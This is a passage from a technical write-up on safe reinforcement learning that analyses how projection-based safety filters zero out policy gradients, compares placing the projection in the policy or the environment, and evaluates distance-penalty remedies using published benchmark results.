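If f stations remain below capacity, the Jacobian has rank f − 1, and the surviving gradient can only move bikes among those stations. A proposal is projected onto a corner when its lowest entry is at least 25 below the next lowest. For example, (0, 30, 40, 50, 60) becomes (10, 35, 35, 35, 35).

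Distance from the set isn't enough to make the gradient vanish. The proposal (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) is 67 units away, but it projects to 30 bikes at every station, where the gradient can still pass through in four directions. The entries also have to differ widely. If they were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 35, only 0.2% of proposals would project to a corner. The share would be 40% with a range of 0 to 150, and 88% with a range of 0 to 1,000. Such large values were possible because the output units in this task were ReLUs, which have no upper limit. But the paper doesn't report how large the proposals were or how many constraints were active.

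Another of its findings also fits poorly with an exact total. Lin and colleagues' own algorithm proposed actions that largely satisfied the constraints in this task, yet a list of real numbers almost never sums to exactly 150. Either Lin and colleagues allowed a tolerance when counting violations, or the five-station constraint was looser. If the total only had to be at most 150, the safe set would be much larger and this explanation would be much weaker.

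A fixed total also changes how to interpret the gradient norms. Part of the critic's gradient may point towards adding a bike to every station at once, which no permitted action can do. The critic was trained on no data in that direction, so this part is extrapolation, and losing it does no harm. With equality constraints, the engineer should remove the components of g along the constraint normals before computing R. Otherwise R will be below 1 even when the policy loses nothing useful.

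### What violation counts add

Lin and colleagues also counted how often proposed actions broke the constraints in their other tasks. On HalfCheetah, a six-jointed running robot with a cap on total power, their algorithm's proposals broke the cap in 3% of steps. The rate was about 15% for FOCOPS, a method designed for limits on long-term cost, and over 75% for PPO, TRPO and SAC, three standard algorithms that sample their actions at random. On the two-joint arm, proposals from PPO, TRPO and SAC broke the torque limit at almost every step.

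These counts don't measure the zero-gradient effect. For PPO, TRPO, SAC and FOCOPS, the projection came after the policy and outside the gradient calculation, so its Jacobian couldn't remove any part of their updates. Their violations show that a policy can keep proposing unsafe actions throughout training when a filter corrects every one. A low count doesn't guarantee good learning either, since FOCOPS still earned a fairly low return on HalfCheetah.

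### Faults that look the same

Three other faults can stall a policy's training in much the same way. Most cases can be told apart by measuring the gradient at the executed action, the proposed action, and the input to the network's output units.

| Fault | At the executed action | At the proposal | Before the output units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-gradient effect | usual size | small or zero | small or zero |
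| Saturated output units | usual size | usual size | small or zero |
| Critic evaluated at unsafe proposals | not used | usual size, unreliable direction | usual size, unreliable direction |
| Solver error | usual size | disagrees with the formula | disagrees with the formula |

A finite-difference check confirms the zero-gradient effect without relying on the critic or on automatic differentiation. The engineer moves the proposal slightly in both directions along the normal and projects each result. In the box example, with the proposal at (2, 0.5), the points (1.99, 0.5) and (2.01, 0.5) both project to (1, 0.5), so the derivative along the normal is zero. Moving parallel to the boundary, (2, 0.49) and (2, 0.51) project to (1, 0.49) and (1, 0.51), so the derivative in that direction is 1. The step has to be larger than the solver's error but small enough to keep the same constraints active.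 At (2, 0.99), a step of 0.02 parallel to the boundary would reach the corner region and make the estimate misleading.

Lin and colleagues call a critic's gradient inaccurate when it is evaluated at actions the critic was never trained on. In the three-station task, two of their baselines took the critic's gradient mostly at infeasible actions, and both learned slowly. Such a gradient can be large and still point the wrong way, so checking its norm doesn't rule out this fault.

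Evaluating the critic at raw proposals can do more damage than the zero-gradient effect. Kasaura and colleagues compared this design with differentiating through the projection, using TD3 on a two-joint arm with the same torque limit and ten random seeds. The first design averaged a reward of −4.65 and the second averaged 19.12, slightly above the 17.57 that TD3 earned with no added constraint.

The engineer can rule out this fault by checking that every action entering the critic is safe. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* stores only executed actions, and evaluates the critic at the projected action in both the policy's loss and the critic's training targets. The critic's slope at the boundary may still be wrong, because all its data lie on the safe side. If the simulator can restore a saved state, the engineer can test the slope by executing the boundary action and one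 slightly inside it from the same state, following the policy afterwards, and comparing the difference in return with the difference the critic predicts. If the system is random, this test needs many repetitions.

Lin and colleagues also blame inaccurate gradients for OptLayer's poor result in the communication task. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their appendix, where they describe OptLayer as projecting the policy's actions when the policy gradient is calculated. They published no gradient norms for that task, so the zero-gradient effect remains a possible cause.

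Saturated output units can also make the gradient vanish. A hyperbolic tangent has a slope of 1 at an input of 0, but only about 0.01 at 3 and 0.0002 at 5. Lin and colleagues used hyperbolic tangents for the robot tasks and ReLUs, which are flat for negative inputs, for the others, so both kinds of saturation were possible in their experiments. Comparing the gradient on the two sides of the output unit shows whether it shrinks there. If it does, changing the projection won't help. Saturation and projection can also both block the gradient in the same policy, and then each needs its own remedy.

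**Solver errors.** Kasaura and colleagues report that the optimisation solver can fail when a proposal is very far from the safe set. They prevented this by passing the network's outputs through a hyperbolic tangent before projecting them, which limits the distance but makes saturation possible. Several quick tests expose a bad solution:

- Projecting the executed action a second time should leave it unchanged.
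- The correction u − a should be a combination of the active normals with no negative weights.
- For flat constraints, the layer's Jacobian should match I − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹A.
- With a convex safe set, R should never exceed 1.

The engineer can also test the measuring code against a known answer by sending a vector of length 1 along the constraint's normal backwards through the layer. With one flat constraint, an exact projection should return zero. The softened projection in *SAGE* should return the vector multiplied by 1/(1 + κ), where κ is the weight of its penalty for violating the constraint, so κ = 4 gives a factor of 0.2. This factor assumes an exact solution of the softened problem, but the implementation stops after a fixed number of solver steps, so a small discrepancy is expected.

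### How much the published measurements establish

Few studies log gradient norms. The bike-sharing plot is direct evidence, but it covers one algorithm on one task whose safe set may be unusually tight. Most of the other evidence comes from returns or counts of corrections, which are not enough to identify the cause.

A policy with a projection layer can still earn a high return, so a poor return is not enough to diagnose a lost gradient. On HalfCheetah, Lin and colleagues found that DDPG with OptLayer had the lowest return of eight methods. Kasaura and colleagues used the same power cap and batch size of 16, but their version of TD3 with a differentiable projection scored 7,053, ahead of the 5,984 for Lin's algorithm. TD3 is a stronger base algorithm than DDPG, and Kasaura's version made about as many gradient steps as environment steps, whereas Lin's OptLayer policy updated once every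 50 steps. Either difference could account for much of the reversal.

Correction counts have a similar weakness, because they can be nearly equal whether or not the gradient passes through the projection's Jacobian. In the quadrotor task of Markgraf and colleagues, the filter made 199.7 corrections on average when the projection was part of the policy and the gradient passed through the Jacobian, and 194.2 when the projection was part of the environment and the gradient did not.

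## Choosing whether the projection belongs to the policy or to the environment

Both of those quadrotor policies ran behind the same filter and differed only in how the training code accounted for it. An engineer can treat the projection as the last layer of the policy, which Markgraf and colleagues call safe policy RL (SP-RL), or as part of the unknown system that the policy controls, which they call safe environment RL (SE-RL). In both cases the system receives the executed action, but the critic learns a different function and the policy update uses different derivatives.

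### What each arrangement trains and differentiates

When the projection belongs to the policy, the training code stores the executed action a, the reward r and the next state s′. The critic Q(s, a) learns the return of safe actions only. Its training target is r + γQ(s′, P(μ(s′))), so the code must also project the policy's proposal for the next state. To update the policy, the code projects the current proposal and follows Jᵀg, the critic's gradient backpropagated through the projection.

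With the projection in the environment, the code stores the proposal u instead. The critic, Q_env(s, u), estimates the return when the policy proposes u and the filter corrects it. The target r + γQ_env(s′, μ(s′)) contains no projection, and the policy follows the gradient of Q_env at the proposal, as in ordinary DDPG. The filter doesn't have to be differentiable. The learning algorithm stays unchanged, so any guarantees it had still apply.

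The projection takes much more computation in the policy than in the environment. Suppose TD3 trains on batches of 100 samples, updating its critic at every time step and its policy at every second one. With the projection in the environment, the code solves one projection per step, for the action it executes. With the projection in the policy, it solves about 150 more per step, 100 for the critic's targets and an average of 50 for the policy updates. It must also differentiate the projections in the policy updates.

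One reason to put the projection in the policy is that the safety limits may change later. The stored data then pairs each executed action with its outcome, and these records remain accurate under new limits because they describe only the system. If the projection is in the environment, the data pairs each proposed action with an outcome that also depends on the old limits.

### A hybrid that trains on one action and differentiates at another

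When the projection is part of the policy, the critic should be trained on the executed action. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises this because otherwise "the value function assigns outcomes to actions that were never actually applied". The advice is too strict as a general rule, since Q_env is a well-defined function of the proposed action. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists training records with either the proposed or the executed action as legitimate options.

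The advice causes trouble when an engineer follows it without changing the rest of a standard algorithm. This produces the baseline that did so badly on the two-joint arm, which trains the critic on executed actions but differentiates it at raw proposals.

The box example shows why more data can't fix it. The critic −(a₁ − 0.5)² − a₂² has the gradient (−3, −1) at the proposal (2, 0.5), which points back towards the box. Adding the term 4·max(0, a₁ − 1)² leaves the critic unchanged inside the box but makes the gradient at (2, 0.5) equal to (5, −1), which pushes the proposal further out. The filter never lets the system execute an action outside the box, so both critics fit every executed action perfectly and no observation can distinguish them.

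Even a critic that extrapolated perfectly could lead the policy to the wrong action, because the safe action closest to the unrestricted optimum is generally not the best safe action. Gros and colleagues make this point about Q-learning, where the controller picks the action with the best estimated value and the filter then projects it. If the value in the same box is −(a₁ − 2)² − (a₂ − a₁ + 1.5)², the best unrestricted action is (2, 0.5), which projects to (1, 0.5), where the value is −2. But the best safe action is (1, −0.5), with a value of −1.

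The hybrid does little harm if the policy rarely proposes unsafe actions, but it can fail badly under tight limits. On a two-legged walking robot with two constraints, Kasaura and colleagues measured a score of 856 with the hybrid and 3,959 with a critic trained on proposals.

### Action aliasing makes the critic flat

Putting the projection in the environment removes the Jacobian from the policy update, but Markgraf and colleagues prove that the plateau remains. Their proof relies on action aliasing, where different proposals project to the same action. If n is a direction in the normal cone at a boundary point b, every proposal b + ζn with ζ > 0 projects to b, so they all lead to the same reward and the same next state (or the same probabilities of each, if the system is random).

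Their flat-critic lemma follows in one step. The value of a proposal is the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

Q_env(s, u) = E[ r + γV(s′) ]

r and s′ depend on u only through the executed action, so Q_env(s, b + ζn) = Q_env(s, b) for every ζ > 0. An exact critic therefore has no slope along n.

In the box example, Q_env is the plateau function F(u) = Q(P(u)), whose gradient at (2, 0.5) is (0, −1), the same vector that the Jacobian produced. The two arrangements agree in general because Q_env(s, u) = Q(s, P(u)), and the chain rule gives its gradient with respect to u as Jᵀg. With exact critics, moving the projection into the environment therefore does not change the policy's gradient, and any zeros caused by the projection now come from the critic's gradient instead of a separate Jacobian.

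In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that aliasing also makes the critic's learning ambiguous and may bias its estimates. Aliasing does make the policy gradient less informative, but it doesn't give the critic contradictory data, because different proposals with identical outcomes have the same correct value. Any bias must come from the network's failure to fit that constant value, or from the sharp bend at the boundary, whose position can change from state to state.

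Cao and colleagues also describe filters that replace any unsafe action with one from a fallback controller. In a given state, these filters alias every unsafe proposal to the same executed action, so no direction carries a signal. Projection still preserves the signal in directions along the boundary.

Because the critic is flat, a policy trained with a filter may never learn to propose safe actions. *CBF-RL* (2025) reports that a robot policy trained with a filter and no other safety signal performed well while the filter was active and much worse without it. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained SAC with a filter to steer teams of robots. When they removed the filter, the robots collided in 98% of episodes. Gadipudi et al. attribute the collisions to the critic overvaluing unsafe proposals. This is accurate only for the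 unfiltered system, because Q_env can be exactly right for the filtered system and doesn't measure what happens without the filter.

### Why an inaccurate critic can do better

A neural network rarely fits a plateau exactly. It tends to round off the bend at the boundary, which can leave a slight slope where the true function is flat. The zeros in the projection's Jacobian don't depend on the critic, so this fitting error can't remove them. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expect aliasing to do more damage when the projection is in the policy.

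To see how much rounding could help, suppose the learned critic in the box example equals F blurred by a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. At the proposal (2, 0.5), the slope in the first coordinate is then −0.014 instead of 0. This is far shallower than the slope of −1 just inside the boundary, but it has the right sign and steepens as the proposal approaches the box, reaching −0.075 at a first coordinate of 1.5. With a step size of 0.1, the proposal would enter the box after about 200 steps, whereas with the exact critic it would never enter.

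The blur also moves the critic's peak from 0.5 to about 0.76. A policy that reached this peak would have a true value of about −0.07, still much better than the −0.25 it gets on the plateau.

On a plateau, the critic's slope comes entirely from its error, so it can push the proposal away from the box as well as toward it. Even when the error helps, the benefit may fade, because more training on unsafe proposals should make the critic flatter.

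The single-state illustrations of Markgraf and colleagues show both outcomes. In the quadrotor task, the learned critic was so flat that the proposed action never reached the safe set, and projecting it would not have given the best safe action. In the navigation task, the proposed action also stayed outside the safe set, but it settled on the normal line through the best safe action. The filter would therefore have executed the best safe action, whereas the policy version got stuck at a vertex.

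### Shared optimal values do not provide a way off the plateau

Markgraf and colleagues also prove that the two arrangements have the same optimal value function. The first part of the proof compares a single policy in both. In each, a state leads to a proposed action, the projection maps the proposal to an executed action, and the executed action leads to a reward and a next state. The arrangements differ only in whether the projection counts as the end of the policy or the start of the environment, so the same parameters earn the same expected return from every state.

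The second part shows that neither arrangement can represent a better safe policy than the other. Every safe action is its own projection, so for any policy over safe actions, some policy over proposals executes the same actions with the same probabilities.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) gives a related result for projection in the environment. If the filter prevents every violation and otherwise restricts the policy as little as possible, a learning algorithm with the usual convergence guarantees, trained in the filtered environment, converges to the best policy that satisfies the constraints.

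These results offer little help when a policy is stuck on a plateau, because they describe the best achievable return, while gradient ascent depends on the slope at the current proposal. In the box example, (0.5, 0) is the best proposal in both arrangements, but a policy at (2, 0) has a zero gradient in both. A convergence guarantee can also carry over to the filtered system only if the algorithm already has one, and DDPG with neural networks has no guarantee of finding the global optimum even without a filter.

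### Policies that sample their actions

Algorithms that sample their actions and raise the probability of the good ones don't differentiate the critic with respect to the action. Their policy is a probability distribution π_θ(u|s), often a normal distribution whose mean and spread come from the network, and the score-function estimator gives its gradient:

∇_θ J = E[ ∇_θ log π_θ(u|s) · A(s, a) ], with a = P_s(u)

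The advantage A measures how much better the outcome was than the average for that state. The parameters θ change the probability of each proposal, but once a proposal is drawn, its projection doesn't depend on θ. The estimator uses only the outcome of the projection, so J doesn't appear in it.

The policy gradient must use the log-density of the proposed action, not the executed one. If the policy in the box example draws each coordinate independently around the mean (2, 0.5) with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 98% of its executed actions lie on the edge a₁ = 1, including about 15% of all executed actions that lie exactly at the corner (1, 1). An ordinary probability density cannot describe a distribution that puts positive probability on an edge or a single point, so the unbiased gradient of Gros and colleagues uses the density of the proposals.

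For advantage actor-critic (A2C), this makes the choice of arrangement irrelevant. Its critic estimates only the value V(s) of a state, and it builds the advantage from terms of the form

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

which contain neither the proposal nor the executed action. The score uses the proposal in both arrangements. Markgraf and colleagues conclude that, from the same starting parameters, every later update is identical. The two arrangements are then two descriptions of one program, and their A2C results match to the last digit. The proof requires a critic that takes only the state as input. With a critic that also takes an action, the two versions could differ again.

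Markgraf and colleagues don't cover PPO or SAC in their theory. The argument seems to extend to PPO with a state-value critic, because PPO compares the new and old probabilities of a sampled action and doesn't differentiate through the filter. *FAITH* (2026) trains its task policy this way, using PPO with the probabilities of the proposed actions and the returns obtained with the filter running.

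### What aliasing still does to random policies

Random sampling blurs the plateau as an inaccurate critic does, but here the blurring is intended. For the policy just described, the expected gradient for the first coordinate of the mean is again −0.014, because averaging F over normally distributed proposals is the same calculation as blurring it. This gradient comes from the 2.3% of proposals whose first coordinate is below 1.

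Such a weak signal is hard to separate from noise. Proposals that differ only in how far they are outside the box have the same advantage, so on average they provide no information about the first coordinate, but each one still adds noise. Even with exact advantages, it takes about 2,600 samples from this one state for the expected gradient to be as large as its standard error. Policies also tend to become less random as they train, and if the standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the expected gradient shrinks by a factor of about 500.

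The A2C results suggest that this matters in practice. On the pendulum task, A2C averaged a return of −177.1 with 170 corrections per episode, while TD3 stayed near −11 in both arrangements. A penalty on the distance between the mean and its projection raised A2C's return to about −8, so it could learn the task once it had a signal pointing inward. On the quadrotor, A2C averaged −66.1 with 199.9 corrections. It did better on navigation (−19.5) and energy management (−14.1), where it beat TD3 in both arrangements, though only slightly on energy management.

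SAC also samples its actions, but it differentiates through the sample. The proposal is a function of the network's output and a random number, for example u = μ_θ(s) + σ_θ(s)ε before squashing, and SAC backpropagates the critic's gradient through this function. If the projection is the policy's last layer, the gradient again includes the projection's Jacobian, which has a separate value for each sample. In the box example, 97.7% of samples would then contribute nothing to the first coordinate, and the other 2.3% would contribute about −0.63 on average, so the mean is again −0.014.

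Projection in the policy is also a problem for SAC, whose entropy term rewards randomness and requires the probability density of the final action. Closest-point projection can send a whole region to one point, where no such density exists, so Kasaura and colleagues think the combination may be infeasible. They instead put the projection in the environment, where SAC can use the density of its proposed actions. The critic then takes these proposals as input, and its plateau returns. On that plateau, the critic does not counteract the entropy term, which widens the distribution of proposals. Some of the additional proposals may land inside the safe set, but others land further outside it.

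### TD3 without remedies on four tasks

Markgraf and colleagues compared the arrangements on four simulated tasks:

- The pendulum has to balance upright, with a single torque as its action.
- The quadrotor moves in a vertical plane and has to hover at a set position using two thrusts.
- In the navigation task, a point-like robot accelerates towards a goal past three obstacles, at least one of which always stands in the way.
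- In the energy task, the policy runs a building's battery and heat pump, and has to hold the indoor temperature near a target while keeping electricity costs low.

The tasks differ in where good actions lie. The pendulum and quadrotor have safe sets centred on the position they should hold, so the best action is often well inside the limits. In the navigation task, the shortest path runs close to the obstacles, so the best safe action is usually on the boundary. In the energy task, the best action's position depends on whether comfort or cost matters more at that moment.

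They trained each version seven times and tested every trained policy with ten random seeds. They tuned the other training settings on the algorithm without a filter and kept them fixed, so neither arrangement had settings chosen for it. The table gives means and standard deviations at test time. All returns are negative, and values closer to zero are better. The last column is the training time with the projection in the policy divided by the training time with it in the environment.

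| Task | Return, environment | Return, policy | Corrections, environment | Corrections, policy | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 ± 7.2 | −10.5 ± 7.4 | 0.01 ± 0.2 | 4.1 ± 5.1 | 6.0 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 ± 6.8 | −66.3 ± 16.8 | 194.2 ± 14.0 | 199.7 ± 0.6 | 12.0 |
| Navigation | −34.2 ± 20.1 | −51.3 ± 23.0 | 83.9 ± 34.0 | 81.7 ± 35.2 | 3.6 |
| Energy management | −16.1 ± 8.8 | −26.5 ± 19.3 | 17.2 ± 7.4 | 23.0 ± 0.1 | 12.3 |

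The environment version did better on three tasks, and the two versions nearly tied on the pendulum. How much better is uncertain, because the spreads are wide and only the seven training runs are independent. If all of the spread comes from differences between runs, which is the most pessimistic assumption, the evidence is strongest for the quadrotor, where the gap is about 2.5 standard errors, compared with about 1.5 for navigation and 1.3 for energy management.

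On the harder tasks, several runs of the policy version never converged, which the averages don't show. The training curves varied widely as a result, and Markgraf and colleagues blame these runs for the poor test results. They saw no such failures with the projection in the environment. An engineer who trains a single policy with the projection in the policy therefore risks outright failure, rather than a moderate loss in every run.

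The pendulum example shows that how often the gradient is lost matters more than how much of it is lost in a single state. The pendulum's action has only one coordinate, so an active constraint removes the whole gradient. But the filter corrected only about four actions per episode, and updates from the many proposed actions that were already safe were evidently enough to train the network.

The quadrotor results are harder to explain by the blurred critic alone. The environment version got a much better return than the policy version but needed almost as many corrections, when it should have needed far fewer if the critic's rounding had brought proposals back inside the safe set. The corners of the safe set may explain this. At a corner the Jacobian is zero and the executed action can't move, but a slightly rounded critic may push the proposal far enough for the executed action to slide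 along an edge, even though the proposal stays unsafe. The navigation illustration fits this account, but Markgraf and colleagues have not tested it, since they published returns and corrections but not the slopes of their critics.

The extra training time depends mainly on how hard the projection is to solve. In the navigation task, the solver only has to find the closest point in a known zonotope. In the other three tasks, it has to ensure that every state the system could reach next lies inside a safe set, which adds many variables and constraints. Markgraf and colleagues used cvxpylayers, a general-purpose library for differentiating through optimisation problems, and expect newer software to reduce the extra time. When the safe action set is defined by a few linear constraints, using the formula I − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹A avoids differentiating through the solver, although the code must still project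 every sample in the batch.

For a deterministic policy without any remedy, it is therefore better by default to put the projection in the environment, because returns were at least comparable on all four tasks and it took much less computation. This ranking applies only to the plain versions. With an added penalty, at least one policy version matched or beat the penalised environment version on every task.

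## Penalising the distance between proposed and executed actions

The return is flat outside the safe action set, but the distance between the proposed and executed actions grows as the proposal moves further from the set. A penalty that increases with this distance therefore gives the policy a gradient to follow there. An engineer can add the penalty to the policy's loss, subtract it from the reward, or train a second critic to predict it.

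### The gradient of the squared distance

The simplest version is the per-sample loss, which the training code adds to the policy's loss for every state in the batch:

L(u) = c‖a − u‖², with a = P_s(u)

The weight c sets its strength. Because the executed action a also depends on the proposal u, the chain rule gives

∇L = 2c(I − J)ᵀ(u − a)

where J is again the Jacobian of the projection. Moving the proposal slightly along u − a doesn't change the executed action, so J maps u − a to zero. J is also symmetric, so its transpose does the same, and only one term remains:

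∇L = 2c(u − a)

This holds for both flat and curved boundaries. It also means the code can treat the executed action as a constant when it differentiates this loss and still get the same gradient, so the penalty doesn't require the solver's derivative.

The vector u − a is perpendicular to the boundary, so the penalty acts only in directions where the critic's gradient is missing and doesn't affect the tangential part. With one active constraint, the penalty supplies a gradient along the only missing direction. At a corner, several directions are missing, and the penalty supplies only one vector in the space they span.

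The penalty always pulls the proposed action towards the boundary, whatever the critic has learned. It therefore doesn't recover the component of the critic's gradient that the projection removed. That component may point into the safe set or out of it, depending on where the better actions are.

### The box example with a penalty

With a step size of 0.1 and c = 1, the first step moves the proposal from (2, 0.5) to (1.8, 0.4), because the critic contributes (0, −1) to the update and the penalty contributes (−2, 0). Each step multiplies the excess over the limit by 1 − 2 · 0.1 · 1 = 0.8. The proposal is at about (1.107, 0.054) after ten steps and (1.012, 0.006) after twenty. Its first coordinate approaches 1 without reaching it, so it never gets to the optimum at 0.5.

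The executed action passes through the same points as it did without the penalty and settles at (1, 0) with a value of −0.25, so the penalty doesn't improve the outcome for a single state. However, it leaves the proposal just outside the box, where a small change from another state's update can move it inside and restore the critic's full gradient.

Larger steps can also carry the proposal across the boundary. With c = 6, the first step moves the first coordinate from 2 to 0.8, and the critic's gradient then moves it to 0.5. With c = 25, the first step overshoots the box and lands at −3, the next lands at 7, and the proposal diverges. Momentum, which most optimisers use, can carry the proposal across more gradually. With c = 1 and a momentum of 0.9, the proposal crosses the boundary on the fourth step and eventually settles at the optimum.

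Without momentum or a large step, the squared penalty cannot move the executed action off a corner either. If the proposed action is (2, 3) and the executed action is (1, 1), the penalty shrinks both excesses by the same proportion, so the executed action stays at (1, 1).

### Leaving out the square

Penalising the squared distance doesn't push a proposed action across the boundary, because the gradient shrinks to zero as the action approaches it, while the plain distance penalty c‖u − a‖ has a gradient of length c everywhere outside the safe set. With c = 1 and a step size of 0.1, one gradient descent step on the plain distance moves a proposal from (1.05, 0) to (0.95, 0), which is inside the box.

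A penalty with a constant slope can make the proposal oscillate when the best safe action lies on the boundary. Suppose the critic's peak is at 3 instead of 0.5. From (0.95, 0), the critic pushes the proposal out to 1.36, and the penalty then takes four steps to bring it back to 0.96, where the cycle begins again. The executed action is usually the optimal (1, 0), with a value of −4, but at 0.96 the value drops to −4.16. A smaller step size reduces the oscillation.

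An engineer could also keep the squared distance but measure it to a slightly smaller safe set, such as |a₁| ≤ 0.95, so that the penalty has a nonzero slope at the true boundary. The filter should still use the full set, so that it never corrects a safe action.

### Penalties before the per-sample loss

Most early penalties measured constraint violation instead of distance. In 2017, Pham and colleagues scaled every constraint so that its normal had length 1, then used the unsquared length of the vector of violations as the penalty. For a single flat constraint, this penalty equals the distance to the safe set.

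Pham and colleagues used this penalty in a two-step update for their simulated six-joint arm. The first step trained the policy on its proposed actions, with the violation subtracted from the reward. The second trained it on the executed actions with the ordinary reward. The policy needed 3,250 episodes to reach an average reward of 700, compared with 4,950 when it learned only from proposed actions and ordinary rewards, and 5,350 without a filter. A policy that learned only from executed actions never reached 700. Pham and colleagues suspect that the executed actions were initially too far from what the policy would have sampled.

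The two-step update therefore needed about a third fewer episodes, but it isn't clear which step was responsible because no run used the penalty without the second step. The policy also sampled its actions and didn't differentiate through the projection, so the gain is weak evidence about whether the update can repair a lost Jacobian direction.

Bhatia, Varakantham and Kumar (2018), in *Resource Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added a violation penalty directly to the policy's gradient. Their policies allocated ambulances to base stations and bikes to docking stations, with limits on the total, each location and whole regions. The penalty was the sum of the amounts by which a proposed allocation broke these limits. Bhatia and colleagues tuned its weight separately for each problem and chose 1,000 for the ambulances and 100,000 for the bikes.

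Bhatia and colleagues used the hybrid design, which trains the critic on executed actions and differentiates it at raw proposals. That update contains no projection Jacobian, so the penalty instead served to keep proposals close to the actions the critic was trained on. They describe the method as theoretically ad hoc.

A violation penalty takes little compute because it needs no projection, but it can become weak near a sharp corner. Suppose two constraints with normals (0.1, 0.995) and (0.1, −0.995) form a narrow wedge with its corner at the origin. The proposal (1, 0) is a distance of 1 from the safe set but violates each constraint by only 0.1. The two gradients nearly cancel, so the sum of the violations has a slope of 0.2, compared with 1 for the distance.

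The squared distance comes from Chen, Donti and colleagues (2021), in *Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization*. Their method, PROF, makes the projection the last layer of the policy and adds the per-sample loss with a weight of 10. They recommend including the term unless the constraints are certain to be active, because without it the policy may miss an optimum in the interior. They also suggest that a filter is probably unnecessary when the best actions are generally inside the safe set. This is true of a trained policy, but an untrained one can still propose dangerous actions.

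In a simulated building, PROF used about 8% less heating than a policy with the same starting weights and filter but no gradient through the projection. On a simulated power grid with 21 solar installations, it kept every voltage within limits for a week of one-second steps. Neither experiment included a run without the distance term, so it's unclear how much the term contributed. In the building, the comfortable setting that needs the least heating lies on the boundary, where the term should matter least.

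Kasaura and colleagues made this comparison using an unsquared violation penalty and ten random seeds per setting. For TD3 with a differentiable projection in the policy, the penalty raised the average reward in six of eight settings, but no difference exceeded two standard errors. This version already performed well without a penalty on most of these tasks, so there may have been little room for improvement.

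The penalty helped the hybrid much more. On the two-joint arm with the torque limit, it raised the average reward from −4.65 to 9.90, about half of what the differentiable projection earned. On the walking robot with two constraints, it raised the score only from 856 to 931, far below the score with a critic trained on proposals. A penalty can keep the policy away from actions the critic wasn't trained on, but it's better to fix the mismatch itself.

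### Subtracting the penalty from the reward

If the projection is treated as part of the environment, the engineer can leave the policy's loss unchanged and replace each reward r with r − c‖u − a‖². The critic takes the proposed action as input, so it can learn that proposals further outside the safe set earn lower returns. Its estimates are then no longer flat outside the safe set, which gives the ordinary policy update a gradient to follow.

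The same change doesn't work when the projection is part of the policy. The critic then receives only the executed action, and many proposed actions with different penalties project to the same executed action, so it can learn only an average of their penalties. Any gradient it learns must also pass through the projection's Jacobian, which again removes the component normal to the boundary.

For this reason Markgraf and colleagues introduced the penalty critic, a second network that receives the proposal. With h = c‖u − a‖² as the penalty at each step, it estimates the discounted sum of all penalties from now on:

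Q_pen(s, u) = E[ h₀ + γh₁ + γ²h₂ + ⋯ ]

The code trains it like an ordinary critic, with the target h + γQ_pen(s′, μ(s′)). The policy then follows the difference between two gradients:

Jᵀ∇_a Q(s, a) − ∇_u Q_pen(s, u)

The first term passes through the projection and the second doesn't, so the second can have a normal component.

Unlike the per-sample loss, the penalty critic also accounts for corrections that an action causes later. For example, a car may accelerate towards a wall while staying within all of its current limits, so that the filter has to brake hard two seconds later. The per-sample loss is zero for the acceleration and becomes positive only when the filter intervenes. The penalty critic attributes part of the later correction to the earlier action, as does a penalty in the reward.

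### Whether the penalty critic reaches the interior

Markgraf and colleagues write that the per-sample loss can only push proposals to the boundary, while the penalty critic brings them into the interior. Their single-state illustration for the navigation task shows both outcomes. But an exact penalty critic wouldn't produce this difference. The following argument for this is not theirs, but it relies on their flat-critic lemma.

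Split the penalty critic into the current penalty and everything after it:

Q_pen(s, u) = c‖u − P_s(u)‖² + γE[ V_pen(s′) ]

Here V_pen(s′) is the expected sum of penalties from the next state onward. Outside the safe set, the next state depends on the proposal only through the executed action. Moving the proposal along the normal doesn't change the executed action, so it doesn't change the future penalties. The slope along the normal therefore comes only from the first term. It equals 2c‖u − a‖, the same as for the per-sample loss, and vanishes at the boundary.

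With exact critics and small steps, the penalty critic therefore stops where the per-sample loss stops. The gradient of its predicted future corrections can move an unsafe proposal only along the boundary. Once the proposal is inside, this gradient can point in any direction and may move the proposal further in. The same argument applies to a squared penalty in the reward.

If a squared penalty does move a proposed action across the boundary into the safe set, the cause must be a large step, momentum, an update from another state, or an error in the learned critic. The first three can also help the per-sample loss. Critic error is specific to the penalty critic, and it probably helps. The exact penalty is zero inside the safe set and bends upwards at the boundary. A neural network tends to round off this bend, so the learned penalty still decreases inwards at the boundary and just inside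 it.

In the box example with c = 1, blurring the penalty with a standard deviation of 0.5 raises its slope at the boundary from 0 to 0.40. With a step size of 0.1, a proposal that starts at 2 enters the box on the eleventh step and then settles at about 0.46, close to the optimum at 0.5. With the same amount of blur in a critic without a penalty, the proposal would take about 200 steps to enter the box.

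An experiment could test this explanation by computing the current penalty exactly from its known formula and using a network only for the future part. If proposals then stopped at the boundary, that would mean the rounding had caused the crossing. An unsquared per-sample loss would be another useful comparison, since it can move proposals across the boundary without a second critic.

### Returns with each penalty

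Markgraf and colleagues tested each of the three remedies with four weights, using the same four tasks and training settings as for the plain versions. The table gives mean returns for TD3, and values closer to zero are better. The reward penalty applies to the version with the projection in the environment, and the other two remedies apply to the version with it in the policy.

| Task | Remedy | No penalty | c = 0.1 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 | c = 2 |
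|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Reward penalty | −11.5 | −13.2 | −29.3 | −23.3 | −45.5 |
| Pendulum | Per-sample loss | −10.5 | −8.1 | −8.8 | −8.3 | −8.5 |
| Pendulum | Penalty critic | −10.5 | −8.7 | −7.6 | −9.6 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | Reward penalty | −49.4 | −49.8 | −43.8 | −43.3 | −42.8 |
| Quadrotor | Per-sample loss | −66.3 | −66.9 | −59.1 | −50.0 | −49.3 |
| Quadrotor | Penalty critic | −66.3 | −62.5 | −53.5 | −54.2 | −44.3 |
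| Navigation | Reward penalty | −34.2 | −34.2 | −32.7 | −39.1 | −48.1 |
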